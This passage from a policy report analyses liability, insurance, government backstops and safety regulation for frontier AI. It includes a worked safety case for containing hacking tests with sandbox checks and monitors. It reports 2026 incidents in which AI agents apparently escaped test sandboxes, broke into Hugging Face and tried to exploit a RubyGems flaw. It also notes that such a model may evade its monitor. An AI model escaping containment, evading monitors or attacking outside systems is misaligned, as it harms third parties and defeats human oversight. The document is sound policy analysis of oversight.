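Under strict liability, the first developer still saves only $100 million by taking the $300 million precaution, because it cannot lose more than it owns. But its competitors now save a combined $400 million if it takes the precaution. They could pay it slightly more than the missing $200 million, and all of them would be better off. Or they could threaten to stop working with it unless it took the precaution at its own expense. Friedman hopes developers would find such arrangements faster than a regulator could write rules, because they understand the technology better.

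### Free-riding and carelessness

No developer in the table would cover the missing $200 million alone, because even A saves only $160 million. A and B could profitably cover it together, but each would prefer the others to pay. Four companies might well reach an agreement, but if 95 companies divided the $400 million equally, each would save only about $4 million and have much less reason to try. Friedman's scheme therefore benefits from the small number of frontier developers.

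If developers pay a competitor to be safe, a company may look careless on purpose to get paid. Threats work better, but only if the other developers can withhold something, such as membership of a shared insurance fund.

An industry that shares losses may also take less care to prevent them. Suppose a reactor accident costs $10 billion more than the operator's insurance covers. An operator with a single reactor would owe about $105 million of that, or roughly 1 per cent, and the rest of the industry would pay the remainder. But the operator would also lose an expensive reactor and face a strict federal regulator, so it has strong reasons to take care apart from the Act. An AI developer may have less to lose in this way, because a model that causes a disaster usually still works afterwards.

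Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible developer pay all it can before the others owe anything, which would leave that developer's incentive to take precautions unchanged. Friedman also considers helping the developer earlier if its collapse would do more harm than good, for example if it was close to a breakthrough in safety. Earlier help would weaken the incentive. In the illustration, if the others started paying once damages passed $10 billion, the precaution would save the first developer only $50 million, rather than $100 million. Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as loans, which would restore some of the incentive if the developer survived to repay them.

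### Whether competitors would police each other

Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices, paying for outside audits and sharing tools that make models safer. They might also set up mutual insurance funds, as large American law firms have done, with better cover for members that take more precautions.

The nuclear industry polices itself to some extent. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to inspect one another's plants and compare their performance. They had been liable for one another's accidents for about two years, at up to $5 million per reactor, but they founded the institute only after Three Mile Island, when they had reason to fear that another accident anywhere would turn the public against every reactor in the country. Shared payments may have helped, but this history does not show that they are enough by themselves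 to make companies police one another.

AI developers would also have to notice one another's problems in time. In 2026, OpenAI's own staff misunderstood the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic discovered its incidents by searching old records that no competitor could have read. Those records contain trade secrets, so developers would be unlikely to share them. An independent inspectorate could read them instead, though someone would need the power to act on what it found.

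Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements between competitors would probably be allowed under competition law, and suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. But the largest developers could use the same exemption to agree on a weak standard, or on one so expensive that no newcomer could meet it.

The scheme also depends on ordinary liability law, as Friedman acknowledges. The other developers owe nothing until a court has held the first one liable. If victims cannot prove carelessness or trace the harm to a model, developers have little reason to watch one another.

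### What careful companies would pay

Both arrangements can make a careful company pay for a careless one. Price-Anderson charges every large reactor the same maximum, however well its operator runs it. Friedman wants safer developers to pay less, but the formula uses computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how big a developer is. A large developer that spends heavily on safeguards would owe as much as an equally large one that spends almost nothing. The formula would reward developers for being smaller, which may reduce risk a little, but not for testing their models or fixing known gaps. To reward that work, it would also need to include audit results from auditors who are hard to fool.

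Even with a perfect formula, a careful developer would sometimes pay for harm it did not cause. Otherwise the loss would usually fall on the victims, who did not cause it either. The developer has less reason to complain than they do, because it profits from the industry and has some chance of influencing its competitors. A victim like the flight-data firm has no such influence and may not benefit from AI.

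That argument weakens as damages grow. Developer D in the table would owe $8 billion. If D has only $5 billion, it goes bankrupt because of a competitor's disaster, and someone else still has to cover the other $3 billion. A cautious developer that foresaw this might leave frontier AI to less cautious ones. Congress could limit each contribution, as it did for nuclear reactors. With a limit of $5 billion, the four developers would pay $20 billion in total and the one at fault would pay its own $20 billion, leaving $60 billion for victims, insurers or taxpayers to absorb.

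## Insurance and government backstops

Insurers could absorb part of the losses that developers cannot pay, but many supporters of AI insurance care more about how insurers could help prevent accidents. An insurer that has to pay for a developer's mistakes has a financial reason to help prevent them.

### How an insurer can regulate a developer

American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers to inspect them and bases its premiums partly on what the engineers find. Suppose an insurer did the same for the developer in the flight-data example and charged exactly what it expected to pay out. Covering the $1 million of possible harm would cost $100,000 a year without a ceiling on requests and $10,000 with one. The developer would save $90,000 in premiums by spending $20,000 on the ceiling, whether or not an accident happened.

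If the insurer could not tell which developers had built a ceiling and charged them all the same premium, building one would save a developer no money. The insurance would then make the data firm less safe, because a developer that had to pay for its own accidents would have built the ceiling.

Besides setting prices, insurers can refuse cover until a customer adopts a safeguard, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). They can also make the customer pay the first part of any loss, exclude certain causes of harm, or reject a claim from a customer that broke the policy's terms. The Institute for Law & AI says insurers do this out of self-interest, because lower risks allow lower premiums, which attract customers, and because every accident they prevent after selling a policy saves them money.

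Insurers have also set standards for whole industries. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment, and American car insurers fund crash-safety ratings. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that those ratings stay accurate because errors would cost the insurers money, whereas an auditor hired by a developer has no such stake.

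### When insurance makes companies safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance can work as regulation only if something already makes companies less careful than they should be, and if insurers prevent more harm than their cover encourages. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

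The first condition mostly rules out accidents that hurt a company's own customers, because they can leave. The lack of care is greater when a catastrophe would fall on third parties. Trout finds several reasons for frontier developers to take too little care: they are racing for market share, competitors can copy their safety research, their founders are overconfident, and one company's disaster would damage the reputation of all. Executives who hold their jobs for a few years may also neglect a disaster that will probably come later, if at all, but an insurance premium charges the company for part of that risk now.

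Trout was surprised to find that the judgment-proof problem was not the main distortion. It seems that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance, and Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that much themselves. Trout thought a $20 billion bill might bankrupt Anthropic, but put the company's annual revenue at about $2 billion, far below what it earns now. Harm of $100 billion or more could still exceed what a developer can pay, but ordinary insurers could not cover most of that either.

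The second condition depends heavily on how insurers compete. An insurer that spends money making a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can charge a lower premium because it did not pay for the improvement. A single specialised insurer would keep the benefit, but under negligence law it might prefer low standards. Courts compare a company with common practice, so a new safeguard that became common would expose every customer without it to liability. Trout therefore thinks insurance works better with strict liability.

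Cyber insurance shows how the second condition can fail. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) discusses a study in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers competed on price, checked customers' security superficially and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have financed more attacks. Trout replies that insurers priced the risk fairly well overall. In 2017, the year of the very damaging WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, insurers' losses were only 32.4 per cent of premiums.

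An insurer can make a profit without making anyone safer, because it can collect enough in premiums to cover its customers' total losses without knowing which customers are careless. AI insurers might likewise charge by a company's size and sector, which would discourage some risky projects but would not reward a developer for adding safeguards.

Insurance can also discourage people from reporting problems. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports David Sacks's suggestion that insurers might refuse to cover executives' personal liability because of an internally reported safety issue. Executives might then act on such reports faster or prefer not to receive them.

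Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI development considerably safer, but only if governments intervene. Without intervention, developers have too little reason to buy cover for catastrophes, and insurers do not want to sell it.

### What developers and deployers can buy in late 2026

Insurers that specialise in AI estimate the biggest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, which would pay for 0.3 per cent of a $100 billion disaster. AI insurers have a reason to exaggerate the liabilities, but even a tenth of their estimate would far exceed either amount. The head of Testudo,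 a British AI insurer, said the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic told investors even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

AI is hard to insure partly because many losses may occur at once. A fire insurer can pay for one burnt warehouse out of the premiums from a thousand others. But Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments. One faulty model could therefore cause thousands of claims at the same time. Insurers also have little history to learn from. Allen notes that false content from AI has cost companies from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund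 policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to many millions. Insurers also cannot easily judge the most dangerous models, because developers restrict access to them.

Most insurance policies held by ordinary businesses neither mention AI nor exclude it. Trout and colleagues estimate that this "silent" cover makes up more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents. It may compensate victims, but it cannot make anyone more careful, because the insurer has not asked about the agent or charged for the risk.

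Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 the company that writes many of America's standard insurance forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and it is considering more for AI agents. Allen counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and reports that state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such requests. Insurers that file are not obliged to use the exclusions, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere.

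These exclusions hurt third parties as well as policyholders. In the earlier example of damaged servers, a deployer with $300,000 owed the data firm $1 million. The firm recovers everything if the deployer's insurer pays, but loses $700,000 if an exclusion applies. W.R. Berkley, an insurer, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the data firm's own lawyer could trigger the exclusion just by alleging AI use in the complaint.

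A small market for insurance against AI failures is growing. AIUC covers customers for up to $50 million if their agents pass an audit, with further tests every quarter. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that, from January 2027, Cowbell will sell small and medium-sized American businesses a policy for agents that exceed their authority or act without approval. Through requirements such as audits, insurers are starting to regulate some deployers, but they have barely begun to address catastrophes that a frontier model might cause.

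### Making developers buy cover

A government could require liability insurance for AI, as nearly every American state does for cars. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for requiring AI companies to carry it, as nuclear plant operators must.

Trout thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve almost nothing. If the law made many developers and deployers carry $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms but let insurers write exclusions, insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes and wait to see what losses occurred. The largest developers would use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives. A captive's money ultimately belongs to the developer, so no outsider has a reason to check the developer's safeguards.

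Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from an insurer that has a high credit rating and is not a captive owned by the developer. For a few hundred million dollars of cover, insurers would probably charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which Anthropic could easily afford. But Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. A government would then have to encourage developers to form their own insurer, or make existing insurers provide the cover jointly. Forcing insurers to provide it would weaken their ability to refuse cover, which is their most powerful tool.

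Some critics worry about insurers' power to refuse cover. If cover is compulsory and nobody will sell it, the developer has to stop, and insurers will have made a decision that many people would want a government to make. Allen concedes that it is somewhat uncomfortable for private companies to set public safety standards without answering to voters, but replies that legislation has often come too late or not at all.

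A $2 billion limit also leaves the insurer with no financial reason to keep a $2 billion accident from becoming a $200 billion one, because it loses the same amount in both cases. This matters more for measures that only limit the damage once an accident has begun than for safeguards that would prevent either accident.

### A mutual, catastrophe bonds and insurable liability

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope with losses in the low tens of billions of dollars and to need help beyond that. They outline several ways to raise more money. The group includes staff at insurers and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, though not every member endorses every proposal.

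Its first proposal is a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Frontier developers would pay premiums into it and cover one another's catastrophes. This resembles Friedman's plan for sharing unpaid damages, except that the mutual would collect money in advance and have its own inspectors. It could refuse to cover a developer that withheld test records from them. Dattani (2026), who also works for AIUC, adds in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that a mutual could enforce standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool safety research.

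A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have very few members. With five, a $20 billion fund would require $4 billion from each, and one member's disaster could empty it while the other four still needed cover. The members would also own the organisation that was supposed to discipline them. A legal requirement to carry insurance would help with this second problem, because a developer could not simply drop its cover when the mutual became strict.

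*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) instead proposes an industry pool for smaller, recurring losses, alongside compulsory private insurance and federal support for the largest losses. Frequent losses are easier to price, but on Trout's analysis they are also where insurance has the least to correct.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors. An insurer might sell $500 million of bonds and hold the money in a trust. Investors earn a high rate of interest, but if a specified disaster happens, some or all of their money goes to pay claims. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could also push developers towards tougher safety standards. This might happen if investors demanded more interest to cover a developer they considered careless. The interest rate would give the public a rough measure of the danger.

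Trout and colleagues are less hopeful. The bonds are expensive because the full sum has to be set aside, and they supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover. Investors also know far less than developers, so somebody would still have to inspect the models and estimate the risk. The specified disaster would be hard to define too. Investors can look up the wind speed for a hurricane bond, but they might argue for years about whether an AI model caused a power failure.

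The third proposal is to make liability easier to insure. For named catastrophes, the developer would be strictly liable, and victims could sue nobody else. If they could also sue the deployer and the cloud provider, each would need insurance against the same accident, and insurers would have to set aside money several times over. Exclusive liability avoids this duplication, but victims could no longer sue a careless deployer.

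Insurers would find it easier to cover developers if the law limited punitive damages, which are hard to predict. Weil, however, wants to extend them to near misses.

### Who pays for the first billion, the next twenty and the rest

These arrangements can be stacked, with each paying only after the previous one has run out. Suppose commercial insurers cover the first $1 billion of losses from an accident, a mutual covers the next $20 billion, and the government pays the rest. The chances below are invented.

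| Who pays | $1 billion accident (2% a year) | $11 billion accident (0.5% a year) | $121 billion accident (0.1% a year) | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurers | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $26 million |
| Mutual | $0 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $70 million |
| Government | $0 | $0 | $100 billion | $100 million |

The government would pay in only one year out of a thousand, but it would bear just over half of the expected cost. A backstop can therefore look almost free for decades and still be the most valuable part of the arrangement. Whether developers pay for the backstop affects both taxpayers and safety.

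### The case for a government backstop

Allen, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that private insurers have covered nuclear accidents and terrorism only after governments agreed to take the largest losses. Britain set up a scheme called Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers out of the terrorism market. The United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A failure in a widely used AI model could cause equally large losses, all at the same time. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed private auditors for AI, funded the study, which also recommends them.

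Hindustan Times reports that some people in the industry have also called for a US backstop. Trout and colleagues stress the damage that follows when insurers leave a market suddenly. After the 2001 attacks, airlines and builders could not get the terrorism cover that their contracts and loans required, so aircraft stayed on the ground and large construction projects stopped. In a worst-case estimate by the group, some of whom sell insurance, an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew in a similar way.

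Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, consider such fears exaggerated or unwarranted and expect an AI insurance market to develop as the cyber insurance market did. Allen replies that if they are right, the backstop will cost nothing because it will never pay out. The government would then spend nothing on payouts, but its promise to pay can still change how developers behave.

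### A free backstop and a priced one

Suppose a safeguard costing $40 million a year would halve the chance of the $121 billion accident. It would prevent $60.5 million of expected harm, so society should want it. Suppose also that the insurers and the mutual charge exactly what they expect to pay out, and that a developer without a backstop would lose its $40 billion of assets once the insurance ran out.

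| Arrangement above $21 billion | Who pays the last $100 billion | Developer's yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No backstop | Developer $40 billion, victims $60 billion | $30.5 million |
| Free backstop | Taxpayers | $10.5 million |
| Backstop with a fixed premium | Government, partly from premiums | $10.5 million |
| Backstop with a premium that follows the risk | Government, partly from premiums | $60.5 million |

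Only the last arrangement makes the $40 million safeguard worth buying. The free backstop is better for victims than having none, but it gives the developer the least reason to be careful, because taxpayers protect its assets too. A fixed premium might stop a developer from launching a model that earns too little to cover it, but adding a safeguard doesn't lower the premium.

One objection to government backstops is that they create moral hazard. The US terrorism scheme makes insurers bear part of the loss but charges them no premium in advance for the federal cover. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in government and industry oppose a liability shield for developers because fear of liability makes developers manage risk. A free backstop would remove that fear for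 the largest losses.

Supporters reply that taxpayers already back the industry, because a government would almost certainly help after a disaster on this scale, whatever it had said beforehand, and developers know this. An explicit promise at least lets the government ask for premiums, security measures and disclosure in return. It could also require private funds to cover losses before public funds do. Allen prefers the layers of the Price-Anderson Act to the terrorism scheme for this reason, as do Trout and colleagues.

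The reply makes a persuasive case for compensating victims but a much weaker one for rescuing developers. A government that feels bound to rescue people who have lost their homes does not have to rescue the company responsible. It could compensate the victims and still take the developer's $40 billion, which would leave the developer with the same $30.5 million incentive it had without a backstop. A risk-based premium would strengthen that incentive.

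Setting the premium would be difficult, since nobody knows whether the chance of the largest accident is 0.1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, but the price need not be exact. In the example, the developer buys the safeguard as long as its premium falls by at least $29.5 million, so a government that underestimated the risk by 40 per cent would still charge enough. The government might also know things that insurers do not, such as the results of classified tests of a model's ability to help build weapons. The larger difficulty may be political, because developers would lobby for a low premium and decades might pass without a disaster to show that it was too low.

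Charging developers a correct premium for the backstop makes them pay for the risk they create, but the money would build up slowly. At $100 million a year, the government would need a thousand years to collect $100 billion. If a $100 billion disaster came in the tenth year, the government would have collected only $1 billion, and taxpayers would have to cover the other $99 billion unless the law let the government recover it from the industry afterwards.

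Allen would prepare the backstop in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents to give the government some evidence for its estimates. Congress would also have to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who decides. The drug company Merck and its insurers, for example, fought for years over whether the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack was an act of war, which Merck's policies excluded. About $1.4 billion depended on the answer, and they settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

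## Duties to prove safety and keep safeguards current

Lawsuits, insurance and industry funds can all make a developer more careful, but they pay out only after an accident, and money can't restore a life or recall a stolen model. The largest harms would also leave a developer unable to pay the damages. Lawsuits work poorly for small harms spread across many people. If a model's bad advice costs ten million people $20 each, the total loss is $200 million, but almost nobody will sue over $20.

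Governments can instead make rules that apply before any harm occurs. In a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell argued that such rules work better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Liability works better when companies understand their risks much better than regulators do, and it is cheaper to run because courts get involved only after an accident. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, since its worst harms would exceed any developer's assets, but developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. Most of the new rules therefore start by requiring developers to share what they know.

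### Who has to prove what

A law can place the burden of proof in three ways. It can require a regulator to show that a model is dangerous before stopping its release. It can require the developer to publish its own assessment but leave the release decision to the developer. Or it can require the developer to show that the model is safe before releasing it.

The choice of legal rule matters most when the evidence about safety is inconclusive, as it often is with a new model. In that case, the developer can release the model if the regulator has to prove danger, but not if the developer has to prove safety. If the law requires only disclosure, the developer can still release the model, but customers, insurers and courts can learn about the doubts about its safety.

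The case for making developers prove safety is much stronger for models that could cause a catastrophe than for AI in general. Suppose tests on ten models are inconclusive, and one of the ten would cause $20 billion of harm. Holding back all ten until better tests can identify the dangerous one would cost society $1 billion per model in lost benefits, or $10 billion in total. That is less than the harm avoided, so developers should have to prove safety. If the dangerous model would cause only $5 billion of harm, holding back all ten would cost twice as much as it saved.

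*Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, describes a different argument for putting the burden on developers. Researchers found that software that predicts how individuals will behave, for example as employees or parents, often works badly, and argued that developers and deployers should have to show that it is not harmful. The EU's AI Act partly adopts this approach for high-risk uses. A provider must complete a "conformity assessment" before selling such a system, but only some assessments require an outside body, and lawmakers have postponed the deadline.

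The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* calls for safety guarantees for the most dangerous systems before anyone builds them. It argues that thieves can steal a model, or a developer can lose control of it, before release. However, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, a guarantee at that stage could cover only the developer's security, testing plans and forecast of the model's abilities.

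### Prior approval for medicines and aircraft

US law has used two systems for reviewing new drugs before they are sold. From 1938, a company had to submit safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) but could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the period. Since 1962, the company has had to wait for FDA approval, which requires evidence that the drug is both safe and effective. A slow review therefore now delays the sale instead of letting it go ahead by default.

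The FDA also gets involved long before a drug goes on sale. A company must submit its plan for the first trial in people and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can stop the trial. Trials usually grow from a few dozen people to hundreds and then thousands. An AI regulator with similar powers could block a dangerous test before it began and then allow wider use in stages, which would resemble the cap on scaling up that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose.

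In aviation, a manufacturer has to show that its design meets safety standards before the regulator certifies it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe DO-178C, an aircraft software standard under which developers document their work so that auditors can trace it throughout the software's life. They argue that this has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability, but they give little evidence for it. If a fault appears later, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, and airlines that miss its repair deadline cannot legally fly the affected aircraft.

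Prior approval can still fail if the evidence goes out of date. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing changed a flight-control program called MCAS so that it could move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had given the regulator still used the smaller figure. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

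AI models change far more often than aircraft or medicines. The Centre for Future Generations notes that someone can remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200 by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new examples). Whoever approves an AI model would therefore need to specify which changes would end the approval.

### A safety case for a dangerous test

A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. It can also list the events that would make that evidence out of date.

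Suppose a developer wants to run 1,000 hacking tests on an unreleased model, similar to the tests that went wrong in 2026. The developer's main claim is that the tests will not affect any outside computer system.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox has no route to the internet | Outside experts spend two weeks trying to get out; an automatic check runs before every test | Any unexpected connection, or a model that is better at hacking |
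| If the model gets out, a monitor detects it before it reaches anyone | Staged escapes, with the time to detection measured | A missed escape, or any change to the monitor |
| Staff who receive an alert stop the test in time | Unannounced drills; written authority to stop any test | A slow or mistaken response |

A reviewer should check the numbers as well as the logic. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of an escape, and the monitor and staff miss 10 per cent of escapes, the chance of outside harm is 0.1 per cent per test. Over 1,000 tests, the chance of at least one harmful escape is about 63 per cent. These figures hold only if the safeguards fail independently. A model capable of leaving the sandbox may also be good at evading the monitor, so the true risk per test could be up to ten times as high.

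OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face break-in would have failed on all three claims. A safety case would have made the early escapes, the missing monitor and the mishandled alert harder to overlook, but it would have protected Hugging Face only if a rule had required someone to stop the tests until there was new evidence.

### Three laws and a bill

Under the EU's AI Act, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that lawmakers left the details to a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It also promises to send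 the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why, but it does not need the office's approval.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. An earlier version of the New York bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not.

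The FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, July 2026 text) is still a bill. It would add outside assessments for "very large" developers, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

| | What triggers a review of safeguards | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
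|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yearly review of the framework; a new model report when the old argument no longer holds, and every six months for a developer's most capable models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | AI Office; outside evaluators in many cases under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Yearly review; a new or substantially changed model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No compulsory outside check; the attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation |
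| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours | A new state office; the attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yearly review; outside assessment at least every six months for very large developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Yearly auditor; licensed assessors; Department of Commerce | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

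Compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI is recent. In July 2025, only China and the EU required it, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Definitions of an incident differ. In California, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face caused neither. The FRONTIER Act would cover any loss of control over a frontier model.

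The bill's 72-hour reporting period would also start as soon as a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the unauthorised internet access that an OpenAI team noticed around 26 May counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 29 May, six weeks before the break-in.

European law is vaguer about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv reports that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but filed no formal report about the German wiki or a May episode involving RubyGems, an online software library. Outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there, which OpenAI said it could not confirm. The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky for companies by stating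 that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, but this does not stop a victim from using the facts in court.

### Duties to update and duties to disclose

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. A developer must review its safety framework every year but has to update it only "as appropriate". It must also follow the framework, so its voluntary promises are binding until it changes them. It can weaken a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Under these rules, a developer is legally safest if it promises little.

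The U.S. House of Representatives bill would likewise let a developer decide whether its framework needs updating. But if an outside assessor concludes that new capabilities have invalidated its earlier finding that the safeguards were adequate, it would have to tell the government within seven days. The developer would then have seven days to tell the assessor what it has done or intends to do. The bill doesn't directly require the developer to carry out the assessor's recommendations, though the Commerce Department could write rules that do.

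The bill's definition of adequate safeguards is also weak. Safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model offers $5 billion of benefits and carries $1 billion of expected harm, and a $10 million safeguard would halve that harm. The model passes without the safeguard because its benefits already exceed the expected harm. Under Hand's formula, leaving the safeguard out would be careless, because it costs $10 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm.

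The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if a danger is imminent, but the government would have to prove the danger. A first order could last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would end after 90 days unless the Secretary again found the danger imminent. By contrast, an unapproved medicine stays off the market however long it takes to gather the evidence.

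Among the laws in force, the AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty to update safeguards. It requires developers to reduce large-scale risks as well as describe them, and the code requires a new report when something undermines the argument for a model's safety. A developer can therefore be in breach if it leaves a safeguard unchanged while the risk grows, even if that safeguard was adequate at release. The Act does not define an acceptable level of risk, so its effect depends largely on how the Commission enforces it.

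### Europe's first enforcement

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. One duty is to publish a summary of the data used to train a model. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so by March 2026, although small open-source teams had, according to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. The Commission also had to rely on companies to volunteer access to their models. By May, it had met Anthropic four or five times about the Mythos model without obtaining access, The Decoder reports in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

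Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Rules in force since 10 August set out how developers must give access for testing and how the Commission chooses independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes an online tool that a business such as the flight-data firm can use to report a suspected breach, though a complaint would not bring it compensation.

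Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, along with guidance on how outside experts should evaluate the models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Constantin cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

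The Commission now plans formal proceedings against both companies over the summer's incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that proceedings could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission itself has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies. In June, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that only 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety. They will have difficulty checking several companies that each employ thousands.

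The companies may argue that the Act does not cover internal testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before release, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype. However, a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during research. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that the Act may not cover future incidents.

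If the official is right, the duty to contain a model begins only after the model has escaped. The Commission could then punish a developer for poor containment but could not require better containment beforehand. The rule would work much like liability, except that victims would receive no compensation. Lawmakers could close this gap by explicitly covering internal activities in the law. The FRONTIER Act's assessments would cover risks from internal use, and its emergency orders could stop development. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to Huxiu, Illinois's new law also covers development, though its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment.

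### Whether the penalties are large enough

In the earlier example of an early release, a two-month delay would cost the developer $600 million, so it would save that much by breaking a rule that required the delay. The penalty for one violation of SB 53 is at most $1 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a penalty of $1 million a day would total about $60 million over the two months, a tenth of the saving. Defying an emergency order would cost $10 million a day, or about $600 million in total, which would only cancel out the gain, though anyone who wilfully defied the order could also face ten years in prison.

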